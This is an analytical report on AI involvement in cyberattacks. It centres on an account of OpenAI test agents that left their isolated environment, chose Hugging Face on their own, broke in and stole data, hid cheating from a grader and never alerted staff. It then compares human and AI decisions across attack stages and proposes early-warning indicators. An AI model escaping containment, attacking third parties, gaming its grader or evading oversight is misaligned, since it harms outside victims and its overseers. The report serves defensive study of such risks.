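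On July 8, agents left the isolated environment OpenAI had intended for the test and reached the public internet. According to OpenAI (2026), they then inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks and looked for a way to get them.

The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's production systems, obtained login details and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used already public login details to access four accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

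### How the companies found out

Hugging Face detected the break-in first, through monitoring software that uses language models to sort security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026). It then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests for help because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

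OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, a security alert notified OpenAI of strange activity inside its own network. The agents' actions in that network had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. A day later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and the two companies established that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI made this public on July 21.

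The companies' accounts don't settle who discovered what. OpenAI first said that its security team discovered the activity internally. California later said in its complaint that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack from Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Both are partly right. OpenAI did notice the trouble in its own network, but by then the break-in had been over for six days and public for three. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behavior to realize that its models were responsible. OpenAI's later timeline shows that this took 12 days from the agents' first access to the internet.

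### The decisions people made

People at OpenAI made several decisions without which the attack could not have happened, or would have been much less likely.

| Decision | What people at OpenAI chose |
|---|---|
| The task | To run ExploitGym, including 198 tasks that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests |
| The test conditions | To switch off safeguards against hacking, and to let some agents work far longer on a problem than OpenAI's products allow |
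| The permissions | To let agents install software through a shared internal service, but not to give them direct access to the internet |
| The monitoring | To watch the network for suspicious activity, while concentrating the automated review of agents' reasoning on internal programming work |
| June 27 | Not to stop a test run after a security alert about it |
| July 5–7 | To repair an internal service that agents had taken over, then resume the hacking tests |

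The choice of tasks seems to have mattered a lot. The agents were leaving messages for one another in the shared service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may be impossible, as ExploitGym's creators had warned. An agent that can't solve a problem and never gives up has more reason to look for the answer elsewhere.

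Switching off the safeguards was more defensible. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, which it can't do if they refuse to hack. AISI also switches off safeguards in its tests. But safety then depends entirely on keeping the agents contained. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its commercial programming product could reduce break-ins outside the test's scope to less than 1% of their previous rate.

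The June 27 decision is the hardest to defend, though hindsight makes it look worse. Staff had traced the alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages and using the internal service to get further into the network, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts these earlier signs in its headline. A week later, the agents' activity made the service unavailable, and staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, deployed fixes and reported the flaw to the software's maker. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were. The tests resumed on July 7, one day before the agents got out.

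During training, the research prototype had earned rewards for probing systems beyond its task, particularly when the tools it expected didn't work. OpenAI had not intended this, but found that such probing increased during one of the model's training runs.

### The missing decision

The agents, not anyone at OpenAI, chose Hugging Face as their target because they inferred that it might have the answers. Shea-Blymyer, an outside expert, called the attack "almost entirely self-directed" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but not to hack another company.

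OpenAI has an interest in this account, since an attack that someone ordered would be much more serious. But METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also examined the agents' behavior independently. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), investigators found that the agents often recognized that attacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, but most continued anyway. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it".

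Only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Some asked one another what was allowed, but no person got to answer. On July 13, agents that had prepared an attack on one of OpenAI's own systems held back until other agents signaled them. In a deliberate attack, a pause before an important step might suggest that a person is deciding, but such a pause can also mean that one agent is waiting for another.

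### A script without an offender

Cornish's script assumes that somebody commits a crime to get something. Much of the Hugging Face case fits this. The agents looked for a victim, prepared tools, broke in and took what seemed likely to help them. The models also sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader, which resembles an attempt to avoid getting caught, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers.

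It is hard to say whose purpose the crime served. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, and stolen answers ruin the measurement, so the crime defeated the company's own purpose if OpenAI is treated as the offender. If the agents are the offenders, their purpose is clear enough, but an analyst would have to explain why hundreds of them had it at the same time, which leads back to the task, the training and the test conditions. A defender such as Hugging Face can still treat the agents as the offenders, because it has to block the same steps whoever is behind them.

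In its first account, Hugging Face described an "attacker" and considered two explanations for the AI behind the agents, either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. It didn't mention that an AI company might have been running a test. Assuming an offender was a reasonable mistake, because Hugging Face's records showed a competent intrusion but not what anyone had intended.

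The method's analysis of facilitating conditions applies best to this case because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The conditions here include impossible tasks, missing safeguards and a run that nobody stopped. The people who created these conditions were not accomplices, but they could have removed them.

### Intent and responsibility

The law has a similar problem, because the main computer crime statutes were written with human intruders in mind. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a person who knowingly broke into another organization this way would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. Whether the act has been violated is a more complex question when an autonomous agent breaks in. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models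 behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

One possible answer is to treat whoever gives an agent its task as the person who acts. On August 4, a US appeals court took roughly this view in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that when a customer sends Perplexity's agent to Amazon's website, the court treats the customer, not Perplexity, as the one accessing Amazon's computers. OpenAI both built its agents and gave them their task. But nobody at OpenAI had asked for anything from Hugging Face, whereas Perplexity's customers had asked for something on Amazon's site. The ruling also concerned a preliminary injunction, so it is a weak guide to this case.

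The question extends beyond OpenAI's case. Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during hacking tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*).

The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the British law of 1990, and asks whether it should be an offense to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause such harm. Even that might not cover this case unless the law defined "release" broadly, because OpenAI says the prototype behind most of the attack only ever ran internally. A coalition of 15 American states has described the events differently. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July.

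### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, partly by misleading the public about its testing. As reported, neither claim requires anyone at OpenAI to have intended the attack. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI allegedly knew that its tests were dangerous, but not that its agents would attack Hugging Face.

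Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state calls the attack foreseeable and says OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is weaker evidence of foreseeability than it sounds, because only incidents before July could have served as a warning. The events of June 27 and July 5 are better evidence, because OpenAI's staff knew by the time the tests resumed that agents had exceeded their limits and that the internal service had been compromised. In the company's favor, staff had tried to fix the problem first, and an attack on OpenAI's own systems doesn't make an attack on another company certain.

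The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company surrender any profits from those practices, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. His first argument could work against OpenAI, since a problem that every lab knows about is easier to foresee, but it has more force as an objection to the state's choice of defendant.

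The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta subpoenaed the company in late September, and the complaint says that OpenAI answered mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

### What to record

A record of offenders' decisions would fit this case poorly, because no person picked the victim, approved the break-in or decided what to steal. An analyst might leave the case out because it had no human offender, or enter it as an attack without human decisions. The second entry would describe the attack accurately but would suggest that people had no chance to prevent it.

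In this case, a record of every human authorization would show who started the tests, switched off the safeguards, granted the permissions, let the run continue on June 27 and allowed the tests to resume on July 7. It should also state what each authorization covered. Permission to attack targets inside a test doesn't extend to Hugging Face, so comparing the agents' actions with the record would show that nobody had approved the attack.

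Such a record would be harder to keep and easier to misread. AI companies run many tests, and most entries would look as routine as OpenAI's did before July. Some important conditions may never have been explicit choices. OpenAI had long reviewed the reasoning of its programming agents more closely than that of agents in research tests, and a list of approvals could miss that habit. The lighter review may have mattered as much as anything somebody approved, because OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The record would therefore need to include missing checks, and only people inside the company could have written those down before the attack.

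## Where human decisions remained and why

In most of the deliberate attacks that AI developers and security companies have described, people chose the target and AI did much of the work inside the victim's network. The table compares seven cases stage by stage. Six were deliberate, and in the seventh OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. GTG-20006 is the Russian espionage operation described in Anthropic's September 2026 report. It targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

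"Shared" means a person and an AI contributed to the stage, for example when the AI worked between human approvals. "AI" means an AI did the work and nobody has reported a person directing or approving it. Resources include money, servers, accounts and access to AI models.

| Case | Choosing a target | Acquiring resources | Gaining access | Moving inside the network | Acting on the objective | Benefiting or withdrawing |
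|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, extortion (2025) | Shared | Unknown | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| GTG-1002, espionage (2025) | Human | Human | Shared | Shared | Shared | Unknown |
| GTG-20006, espionage (2026) | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Unknown |
| Unit 42's campaigns (2026) | Human | Unknown | Human | AI | Shared | Unknown |
| JadePuffer's first attack (2026) | Human | Human | Shared | AI | AI | Unknown |
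| exploit_agent (2026) | Human | Human | AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face (2026) | AI | Shared | AI | AI | AI | AI |

In the six deliberate cases, people handled a stage alone eight times, seven of them before the break-in. AI handled a stage alone four times, all at the break-in or later.

The last stage of the attacks is mostly unknown. Nine of the 36 cells for deliberate attacks are marked unknown, and five of those are in the last column. The companies that reported these cases rarely saw what attackers did after the theft or damage, so the unknown cells are not evidence that humans did the work.

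Some other cells are uncertain too. The main evidence that a person set exploit_agent's scope is that its server held data from French websites. The exploit_agent row also describes the system's design, not confirmed results. JadePuffer's operator may have approved the encryption, in which case that cell should be "shared".

Five explanations could account for the decisions people kept. More than one can apply to the same decision, but they lead to different predictions about what people will still decide as agents improve.

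### Unreliable agents

Offenders may keep a decision because agents get that stage wrong too often. Autonomous attacks remained limited because AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long sequences of stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped produce. The systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where an operation stood, and failed to recover from simple errors without help. People therefore divided operations into manageable tasks, gave strategic guidance and stepped in when something went wrong.

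Bengio and colleagues also found that AI's abilities were uneven. One system finished in the top 3% of picoCTF, a high-school-level hacking competition, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional one. An attacker who can't predict which tasks an agent will fail has a good reason to watch it. The GTG-1002 campaign fits this account, because its operators had to check Claude's findings.

Later incidents made some of the report's statements out of date. According to the report, nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish as of February, but in July OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face, broke in and took data with nobody directing them. The evidence against that statement is weaker for deliberate attacks, because the sentence about exploit_agent that Otto quotes from Google covers only the break-in.

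AI can now reliably complete long attacks, at least on networks without active defenders, so the claim that it can't is also out of date. The newest models finished AISI's best-protected range in every completed run. JadePuffer's agent recovered from a failed login in less than a minute, with no sign of human help. But people still provide strategic guidance in nearly every deliberate attack in the table, as Bengio and colleagues described.

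Bengio and colleagues' explanation, that agents are unreliable, does not fit this pattern well. The failures they list happen during the long middle of an intrusion, so if unreliability were the main reason for keeping people involved, we would expect more people there. Instead, people most often worked alone at the beginning, choosing targets and arranging resources, and the listed failures don't involve either task.

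The agents' unreliability better explains what changed over time. In both cases from 2025, people and AI shared the work inside the network, while in three of the five cases from 2026 an AI apparently did it alone. One would expect this change if people had been compensating for weak agents. The comparison is rough because the attackers, their aims and the companies reporting on them all differed. The evidence would be stronger if one group supervised its agents less after switching to a better model.

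The explanation also predicts that operators step in after errors. But in GTG-1002's campaign, the operators gave approval at fixed points, such as before a break-in or the use of stolen passwords, which Anthropic calls "critical escalation points". A mistake there could have alerted the victim, so the operators may have been guarding against the most harmful errors rather than the most common ones.

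### Offenders' distrust

Offenders may also trust agents less than the agents' record justifies. Checking an agent's work makes sense if it saves more time than it takes. For example, if 10% of an agent's proposals are wrong and an operator who spends 10 minutes on each proposal catches half of the bad ones, the operator prevents one error in every 20 reviews. Checking then saves time if an error would set the attackers back by more than 200 minutes of work. If only 1% of the proposals are wrong, an error would have to set them back by more than 33 hours.

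An attacker who keeps checking the agent's work beyond that point is acting on distrust. But being noticed by the victim's security team could easily set the attacker back more than 33 hours, so even a very reliable agent may be worth checking before a risky step.

In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) examined what people on cybercrime forums thought of AI. They searched a security company's data for discussions from January to July 2025 and found 12,707 threads. After excluding irrelevant ones, such as lists of free AI tools, they kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums.

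Concerns about AI were the focus of 17.6% of the conversations, and half of these were about whether AI was useful. Members complained that AI-written code was full of mistakes and that AI couldn't handle complex tasks. One wrote, "You can't (yet?) base your entire operation on AI."

Members distrusted the people selling AI tools as well. They discussed 27 AI products made for crime, but only six came up more than twice. Experienced members dismissed several as scams or as ordinary chatbots under another name, and some members worried that such a tool would secretly send stolen data to its maker. Members generally agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, and they advised one another to keep confidential information out of their prompts.

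This fear of exposure could explain why people kept control of the first and last stages of a crime, since the police could use the name of the next victim or the account that receives the money. But attackers haven't always kept such information from AI. GTG-1002's operators entered their targets' names into a system that ran on Claude, and the extortionist GTG-2002 had Claude study victims' financial records to decide how much to demand.

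The forum study is better evidence of why offenders avoided AI than of why those who use agents keep certain decisions for themselves. Dupont and colleagues concluded that offenders were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity in the first half of 2025, which was before the GTG-1002 campaign and the spread of its methods. Most of the forum conversations were about chatbots and code, not agents that carry out attacks.

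Posts on these forums may also be insincere. Some contributors were probably undercover security analysts, and professional malware writers have a reason to belittle AI that could take their work. One skeptic admitted to "probably trying to protect my job". Others were willing to delegate a great deal and discussed agents that could negotiate with ransomware victims unsupervised.

Distrust of the agents is a plausible explanation for the human decisions in the table, but it is almost untested. If distrust were the main reason for keeping people involved, groups using the same model would supervise it to very different degrees, and some would keep checking long after they had stopped finding mistakes. Supervision does vary across the seven cases, but for several of them we don't know which model the attackers used, and none of the reports gives the share of an agent's proposals that its operators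 rejected.

### Money, accounts and relationships

Some stages require more than hacking skill, because someone has to pay for servers, hold accounts, and deal with suppliers and buyers. No report of the six deliberate cases shows an AI acquiring all its resources without a person. A person gave JadePuffer's agent its servers, and exploit_agent's user had to supply keys to AI services. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI for their computing power.

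GTG-20006 is the main evidence against this explanation. Its AI workflows researched and registered domains and configured the servers that sent its phishing emails, so an AI can do much of the work of acquiring infrastructure. Anthropic doesn't say who opened the accounts or paid the bills. If a person did this once and the agents used the accounts many times, the human contribution was necessary but small.

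Attackers also get some resources from earlier victims. Anthropic describes several criminals whom it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. They stole keys to AI services in several intrusions and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Such thefts don't involve a supplier, but a person still decided how to use the stolen key.

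Making money seems to depend more on other people's cooperation. One suspected ShinyHunters criminal ran an online shop for stolen payment card records, which needed customers. Another claimed to have received rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies for reporting security flaws, after breaking into both and extorting them. Software can handle much of the selling and correspondence, but customers still decide whether to buy, and companies whether to accept the reports and pay.

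If this explanation is right, better models should remove people from the middle of an attack sooner than from arranging resources and collecting money. Closing an account or arresting a supplier should also stop some operations that a technical defense would only delay. The table fits the prediction about resources, because people did at least part of the work of acquiring them in every case where we know who did it. We have too little evidence to test the prediction about money, because only one of the six deliberate cases provides any about the last stage.

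### Providers' safeguards

Most of the best models run on their developers' computers, so the developers can refuse requests and close accounts, which can create work for human attackers. Anthropic reports that GTG-1002's operators had to persuade Claude to take part at the start of the campaign, because the company trains it to avoid harmful behavior.

Safeguards may also help explain why the 832 banned accounts rarely used Claude inside a victim's network. According to Guru and colleagues, fewer than 12 of these users got Claude's help with common methods of controlling another machine remotely. Anthropic now automatically blocks requests for ransomware development or mass data theft on its most capable models. In the cases it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. The company says safeguards greatly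 reduce those models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks, but its restrictions on who could use Mythos Preview may also have contributed to the lack of malicious activity.

Offenders notice the safeguards. Getting around them made up 12.8% of the topics that Dupont and colleagues recorded, compared with 8.8% for how best to use commercial models in cybercrime. Providers can also suspend an attacker's account. Bengio and colleagues note that this can disrupt experimental malware, found by researchers, that contacts an AI service while it runs.

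Two of the attacks with the least human control also faced the fewest safeguards. OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards against hacking before the Hugging Face attack, and exploit_agent could use models on computers that no AI company monitored. Safeguards may therefore have kept people involved in other attacks, but the lack of human control in these two could have other explanations. Nobody intended the Hugging Face attack, and the exploit_agent attack came more than a year after GTG-1002's, when models were much better.

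A bigger problem is that a working safeguard usually blocks the request or closes the account rather than leaving the decision to a person. The attacker then has to carry out that stage another way or give up. GTG-1002's operators approved the break-ins when Claude was already prepared to carry them out, so those approvals can't have been a response to refusals. Safeguards therefore seem to explain which stages attackers use AI for better than they explain who makes the decisions once AI is in use.

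Bengio and colleagues note that offenders can also avoid a provider's safeguards altogether by running open-weight models offline. In early 2025, forum members liked the lighter restrictions on such models, but several thought the models were far weaker than the leading commercial ones.

If safeguards were the main reason for human involvement, people would intervene mostly just after a model refused a request, and attackers who moved to an equally capable model on their own computers would need fewer people. AI companies could check their own records to see when people intervened. Outsiders would need a lucky find, such as Google's discovery of exploit_agent's exposed server, to check whether attackers running their own models need fewer people.

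### Decisions that cost little to keep

Attackers have little reason to automate some decisions because they take so little time. An operator can name a target in a few seconds, and that choice determines the purpose of the attack. A spy who left it to an AI agent would save almost no work and might get the wrong company's secrets. Human reviews took longer, but in Anthropic's two examples from the GTG-1002 campaign they made up only about 3 to 5% of the working time.

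The same reasoning explains why GTG-2002 used Claude's scans to help choose victims. This criminal wanted money and could extort many different organizations, so the specific victims mattered less.

The time people spend working on an attack doesn't include the time an agent spends waiting for them. Someone who works 40 hours a week is away for the other 128, or about three quarters of the time. GTG-1002's operators kept office hours, so an agent that finished a task in the evening may have waited until morning for approval. Such a delay hardly matters to a spy who plans to stay in a network for months, but it matters a lot to an attacker trying to exploit a flaw before website owners install a fix, as exploit_agent was.

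Approvals also take a lot of time when there are many of them. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, using AI agents for nearly all the work, stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. If a person had spent two minutes approving each set, the reviews would have taken 70 hours, about twice as long as the theft.

If cost is the reason, we would expect people to keep the choices they make once or a few times and hand over to agents those that recur for every victim, password or file. Most of the table fits this pattern, with people setting the overall scope and agents making the thousands of small choices that followed. The campaigns Unit 42 described are an exception, since the attackers broke into each victim's network themselves before handing over to an agent. They did this even though breaking in is a repeated task and exploit_agent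 was designed to do it without a person.

This explanation is easy to misuse, because one can claim that any decision people kept took little time. A fair test would first estimate how much time each decision takes, based on the number of victims and how long a person spends or an agent waits, and then check whether people had given up the time-consuming ones. Even so, it is the best of the five explanations for the choice of target, because it explains why spies and extortionists treated that choice differently. Agents' unreliability would presumably affect both groups.

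### Being present and being needed

All five explanations depend on people having had a reason to stay involved, but their involvement doesn't show that the attack needed them. We can learn from a report what an operator did, but not what would have happened without them. The table would show "shared" both for an operator who approves everything and for one who saves the campaign by refusing a few risky proposals.

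People might also stay involved out of habit, because a superior wants someone to be accountable, or because they want to see how a new system performs. The human approvals before GTG-1002's break-ins may have been necessary with 2025 models but not a year later, or they may never have been necessary. The existence of exploit_agent doesn't settle whether they were needed, because its operator may have accepted failures that a spy agency wouldn't.

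Whether a person is needed also depends on the attack's goal. JadePuffer's agent could destroy a database without its operator's help, but it would probably have needed a person to collect a ransom. The Hugging Face case shows that agents can choose a victim without a person, but not that they would choose one an offender wanted.

Researchers can measure what a person adds by giving the same task to people and to agents. RAND, an American research organization, did this in two stages. Participants in the first study included novices and technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity. They had up to eight hours for capture-the-flag challenges, and some had help from chatbots using the best models of August 2025. Chatbot help made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

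In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in less than an hour, and all of them together cost under $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The person supervising it mainly had to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

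In these challenges, the person needed very little skill. They had to install Claude Code, tell it what to do, and notice when it was stuck. This supports Google's warning, reported by Matthews, that AI could let criminals with limited technical expertise carry out attacks.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Both the models and the way people used them changed between the two studies, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of letting them act instead of only advise. Sperisen and colleagues also ran the agent themselves, and a novice might have had more trouble installing it or noticing that it was stuck. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target.

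The challenges also supplied the target and involved no ransom, so they didn't test the skills a person needs to choose a victim or collect payment. They had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond, and Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include them. Someone who needs no hacking skill to start an agent may still need some to recognize that the victim's security team has noticed it.

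## Tracking human decisions as an early warning

If attackers come to need people less, a record of whether a person or an agent made each decision in each attack should show it. Analysts would add new cases, stage by stage, to the seven already compared, and look for decisions that people used to make but now leave to agents.

Each entry should state how much AI was involved, what the person chose or approved, and how investigators know. It should also distinguish stages where investigators found no human decision from stages they couldn't observe. In JadePuffer's first attack, Sysdig couldn't tell whether anyone had approved the encryption. An analyst who entered "no approval" would have mistaken a missing log for evidence that people no longer make that decision.

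How much it matters that people have handed a decision to an agent depends on the stage of the attack. If attackers stopped approving break-ins, defenders would lose the hours that an agent now spends waiting for its operator. If agents started choosing victims, organizations too obscure to interest a person would face more risk. It also matters why people had kept the decision. An attacker who drops a two-minute approval may just be saving time, and doesn't necessarily have a better agent.

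### Leading, concurrent and lagging indicators

The evidence on AI attacks can be sorted the way economists sort statistics, by whether it changes before, during or after the thing it is meant to track. Building permits, for example, usually fall before a recession, while the average length of unemployment rises after one has begun.

Test results are leading indicators because a developer or a government institute can test a model before attackers get it. AISI's ranges measure only which stages an agent can finish unattended, so an agent that needed one hint and an agent that needed fifty could both fail. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes a method better suited to the record, in which teams of hacking and AI specialists work with a model to assess the minimum human input an agent needs to complete a task. If that minimum fell from five interventions to one between two models, attackers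 could probably soon supervise their agents less.

Data from AI providers are concurrent indicators, because a provider can see an attacker's requests during the attack. The provider could measure, for instance, how long an agent works between messages from a person. Investigated incidents are lagging indicators, because someone has to notice the attack, work out what happened and publish the findings.

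Earlier evidence gives more time to prepare but proves less. A test shows that an agent can do something, but attackers may never use it that way. A provider can see from its records that attackers are trying, but often not whether they succeeded. An incident is the best evidence that humans no longer make a particular decision, but by then there is already a victim.

### The dates in 2026

| Published | Type | Finding | Time since previous row |
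|---|---|---|---|
| April | Leading | A model takes over The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs | – |
| June 3 | Concurrent | The share of banned Claude accounts at medium risk or higher has risen | 1–2 months |
| July 1 | Lagging | Sysdig describes JadePuffer | 4 weeks |
| July 16 | Lagging | Hugging Face discloses its break-in | 2 weeks |
| November 16 | Lagging | Google describes exploit_agent | 4 months |
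| December 1 | Leading | Two models succeed in every completed run of Zero Energy | 2 weeks |

The first three rows are in order of publication, so they don't show a progression from a test to riskier use to an attack within three months. The account study covered March 2025 to March 2026, so the activity came before AISI's April announcement, and some of it was 15 months old when Anthropic published the study. A provider could have used the data at the time, but everyone else received it late.

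The GTG-1002 campaign also doesn't fit the progression well. Claude was doing most of the work inside victims' networks in September 2025, about seven months before AISI reported that any model had finished The Last Ones. The group's operators checked Claude's findings and approved its main steps, whereas AISI's agents got no help. Attackers who help their agents can therefore use them for most of an intrusion before tests show that an agent can complete one alone.

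An estimate of the typical delay would depend on which tests and attacks are compared. Sysdig's report came two to three months after AISI's April result and Google's came about seven months after it, an average of just under five months. But with only two intervals that far apart, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the average from about two years before the test to almost three years after it. The April result may also have had nothing to do with either attack. Nobody outside the JadePuffer operation knows which model it used, and Anthropic had restricted access to the model that AISI tested.

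An average of completed delays also leaves out abilities that attackers haven't yet used. In May, AISI reported that a model had finished Cooling Tower, the simulated attack on an industrial control system. None of the seven cases is known to have involved an agent attacking industrial machinery. The delay for this ability has already lasted more than six months and could last for years, so leaving it out makes the typical delay look too short.

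### Repeated "firsts"

Anthropic called GTG-1002's operation the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. Eight months later, Sysdig announced the first documented agentic ransomware, and in November 2026 Otto's headline called exploit_agent the first fully automated AI cyberattack. All three claims could be right because they describe different things. People approved the main steps in Anthropic's case, and a person chose the victim in Sysdig's. Google's evidence covers finding and exploiting a flaw. Anyone who raised an alarm at each "first" would have raised three in about a year without learning whether AI had taken over the same human decision each time.

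Analysts can avoid this by defining the event before it happens. They might look for a deliberate attack in which the agent's instructions or a provider's records confirm that no person approved the break-in. GTG-1002 wouldn't qualify, nor would the campaigns Unit 42 described, in which people broke in themselves, or the Hugging Face case, which nobody intended. JadePuffer would remain unclear, and exploit_agent would be a strong candidate once someone confirmed a break-in.

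Even with a good definition, a single attack that appears to lack human approval is a poor warning sign. Suppose investigators examine 20 attacks a year in which a person approved the break-in, and miss the approval 10% of the time. The chance that they wrongly find no approval in at least one attack is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Waiting for three such cases would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 32% a year, but it would also delay a real alarm. The share of attacks that appear to lack approval is therefore more informative than the date of the first one.

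A human decision can also move to an earlier point instead of disappearing. An attacker who used to approve each victim might instead give the agent a standing rule for which victims are acceptable. The record should list that rule as a human decision. Otherwise, the agent would appear to have started choosing victims for its own reasons.

### How better detection can look like more autonomy

The record includes only detected attacks, and the chance of detection changes over time. In the account study, for example, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, and changes in detection could have caused some of that rise.

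Suppose 10,000 accounts misuse a model, 3,300 of them at medium risk or higher, and the provider initially catches 10% of each group. It then gets 2.5 times better at catching the riskier accounts and no better at catching the others.

| | Low risk | Medium risk or higher | Share at medium risk or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 6,700 | 3,300 | 33% |
| Caught at first | 670 | 330 | 33% |
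| Caught after the improvement | 670 | 825 | 55% |

The share rises from 33% to 55% although no attacker has changed their behavior. In general, if the true share is p and the riskier accounts become k times likelier to be caught, their share of the caught accounts becomes

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Even a 1.5-fold improvement in detection would raise the share to 42%. Better detection alone could therefore explain nearly all of the increase in Anthropic's figures, though this calculation doesn't show that it does.

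The number of accounts caught would help somewhat in telling whether the attackers or the detection had changed. In the example, the provider catches as many low-risk accounts as before and about 50% more accounts overall. If the attackers had changed and detection had not, it would catch fewer low-risk accounts. But the number of attackers changes too, so it would be better to apply one fixed set of detection rules to the records from both periods.

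The same bias can hide a real change. If the true share rose to 56% while the riskier attackers became 2.5 times less likely to be caught, the observed share would be about 34%. Attackers could cause this by moving their most autonomous work to open-weight models, so a steady figure from one provider is weak evidence that the true share is steady.

Future data from Anthropic may overstate how common autonomous attacks are. Guru and colleagues report that the company is developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps alone or decide where in a network to go next, which will make attackers who use such agents more likely to be caught than others.

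### What MITRE's catalogue can record

Investigators could combine their records more easily if they used a shared vocabulary, and most already use MITRE's catalogue. In June, however, the catalogue still had no entries for how an agent links stages, and Anthropic was discussing possible changes with MITRE.

MITRE has since added AI-related techniques but has not closed this gap. Its October release had five more techniques for attacks on organizations' systems than the April release, but no new tactics. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks direct and indirect prompt injection as new. In both, an attacker gives an AI system malicious instructions, either directly or through material the system reads. These techniques describe attacks on AI, not how independently an attacker's own AI works. In its summary of the release, MITRE also mentions "AI-enabled" techniques, but it doesn't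 mention a category for whether a human or an AI chose the next step.

MITRE's separate catalogue for AI doesn't fill the gap because it covers techniques that target AI systems (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*).

MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, its entry for the GTG-1002 operation, shows how details of human involvement get lost. Most of its descriptions say "the adversary used Claude Code to" do something, whether or not a person approved it. The entry mentions the operator's approval before the data theft, but not the approvals that Anthropic reported before break-ins and the use of stolen passwords. It says data collection happened without human direction, but lists this under a technique for automated collection that also covers ordinary scripts. Searching the catalogue by technique would therefore not distinguish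 GTG-1002 from an attacker using a well-written script.

Another MITRE tool may be more suitable. *Attack Flow* (Cunningham and Robbins, 2026) describes a new version of it, released on July 30, that represents an intrusion as connected actions, conditions and decision points instead of a list of techniques. Users can define their own tags and attach them to any part of the diagram. Cunningham and Robbins suggest tagging, for example, whether defenders detected an action, but an analyst could tag each link "person", "agent" or "unknown". The tool also works with MITRE's fraud catalogue, so one diagram could run from the break-in to the conversion of stolen assets into money.

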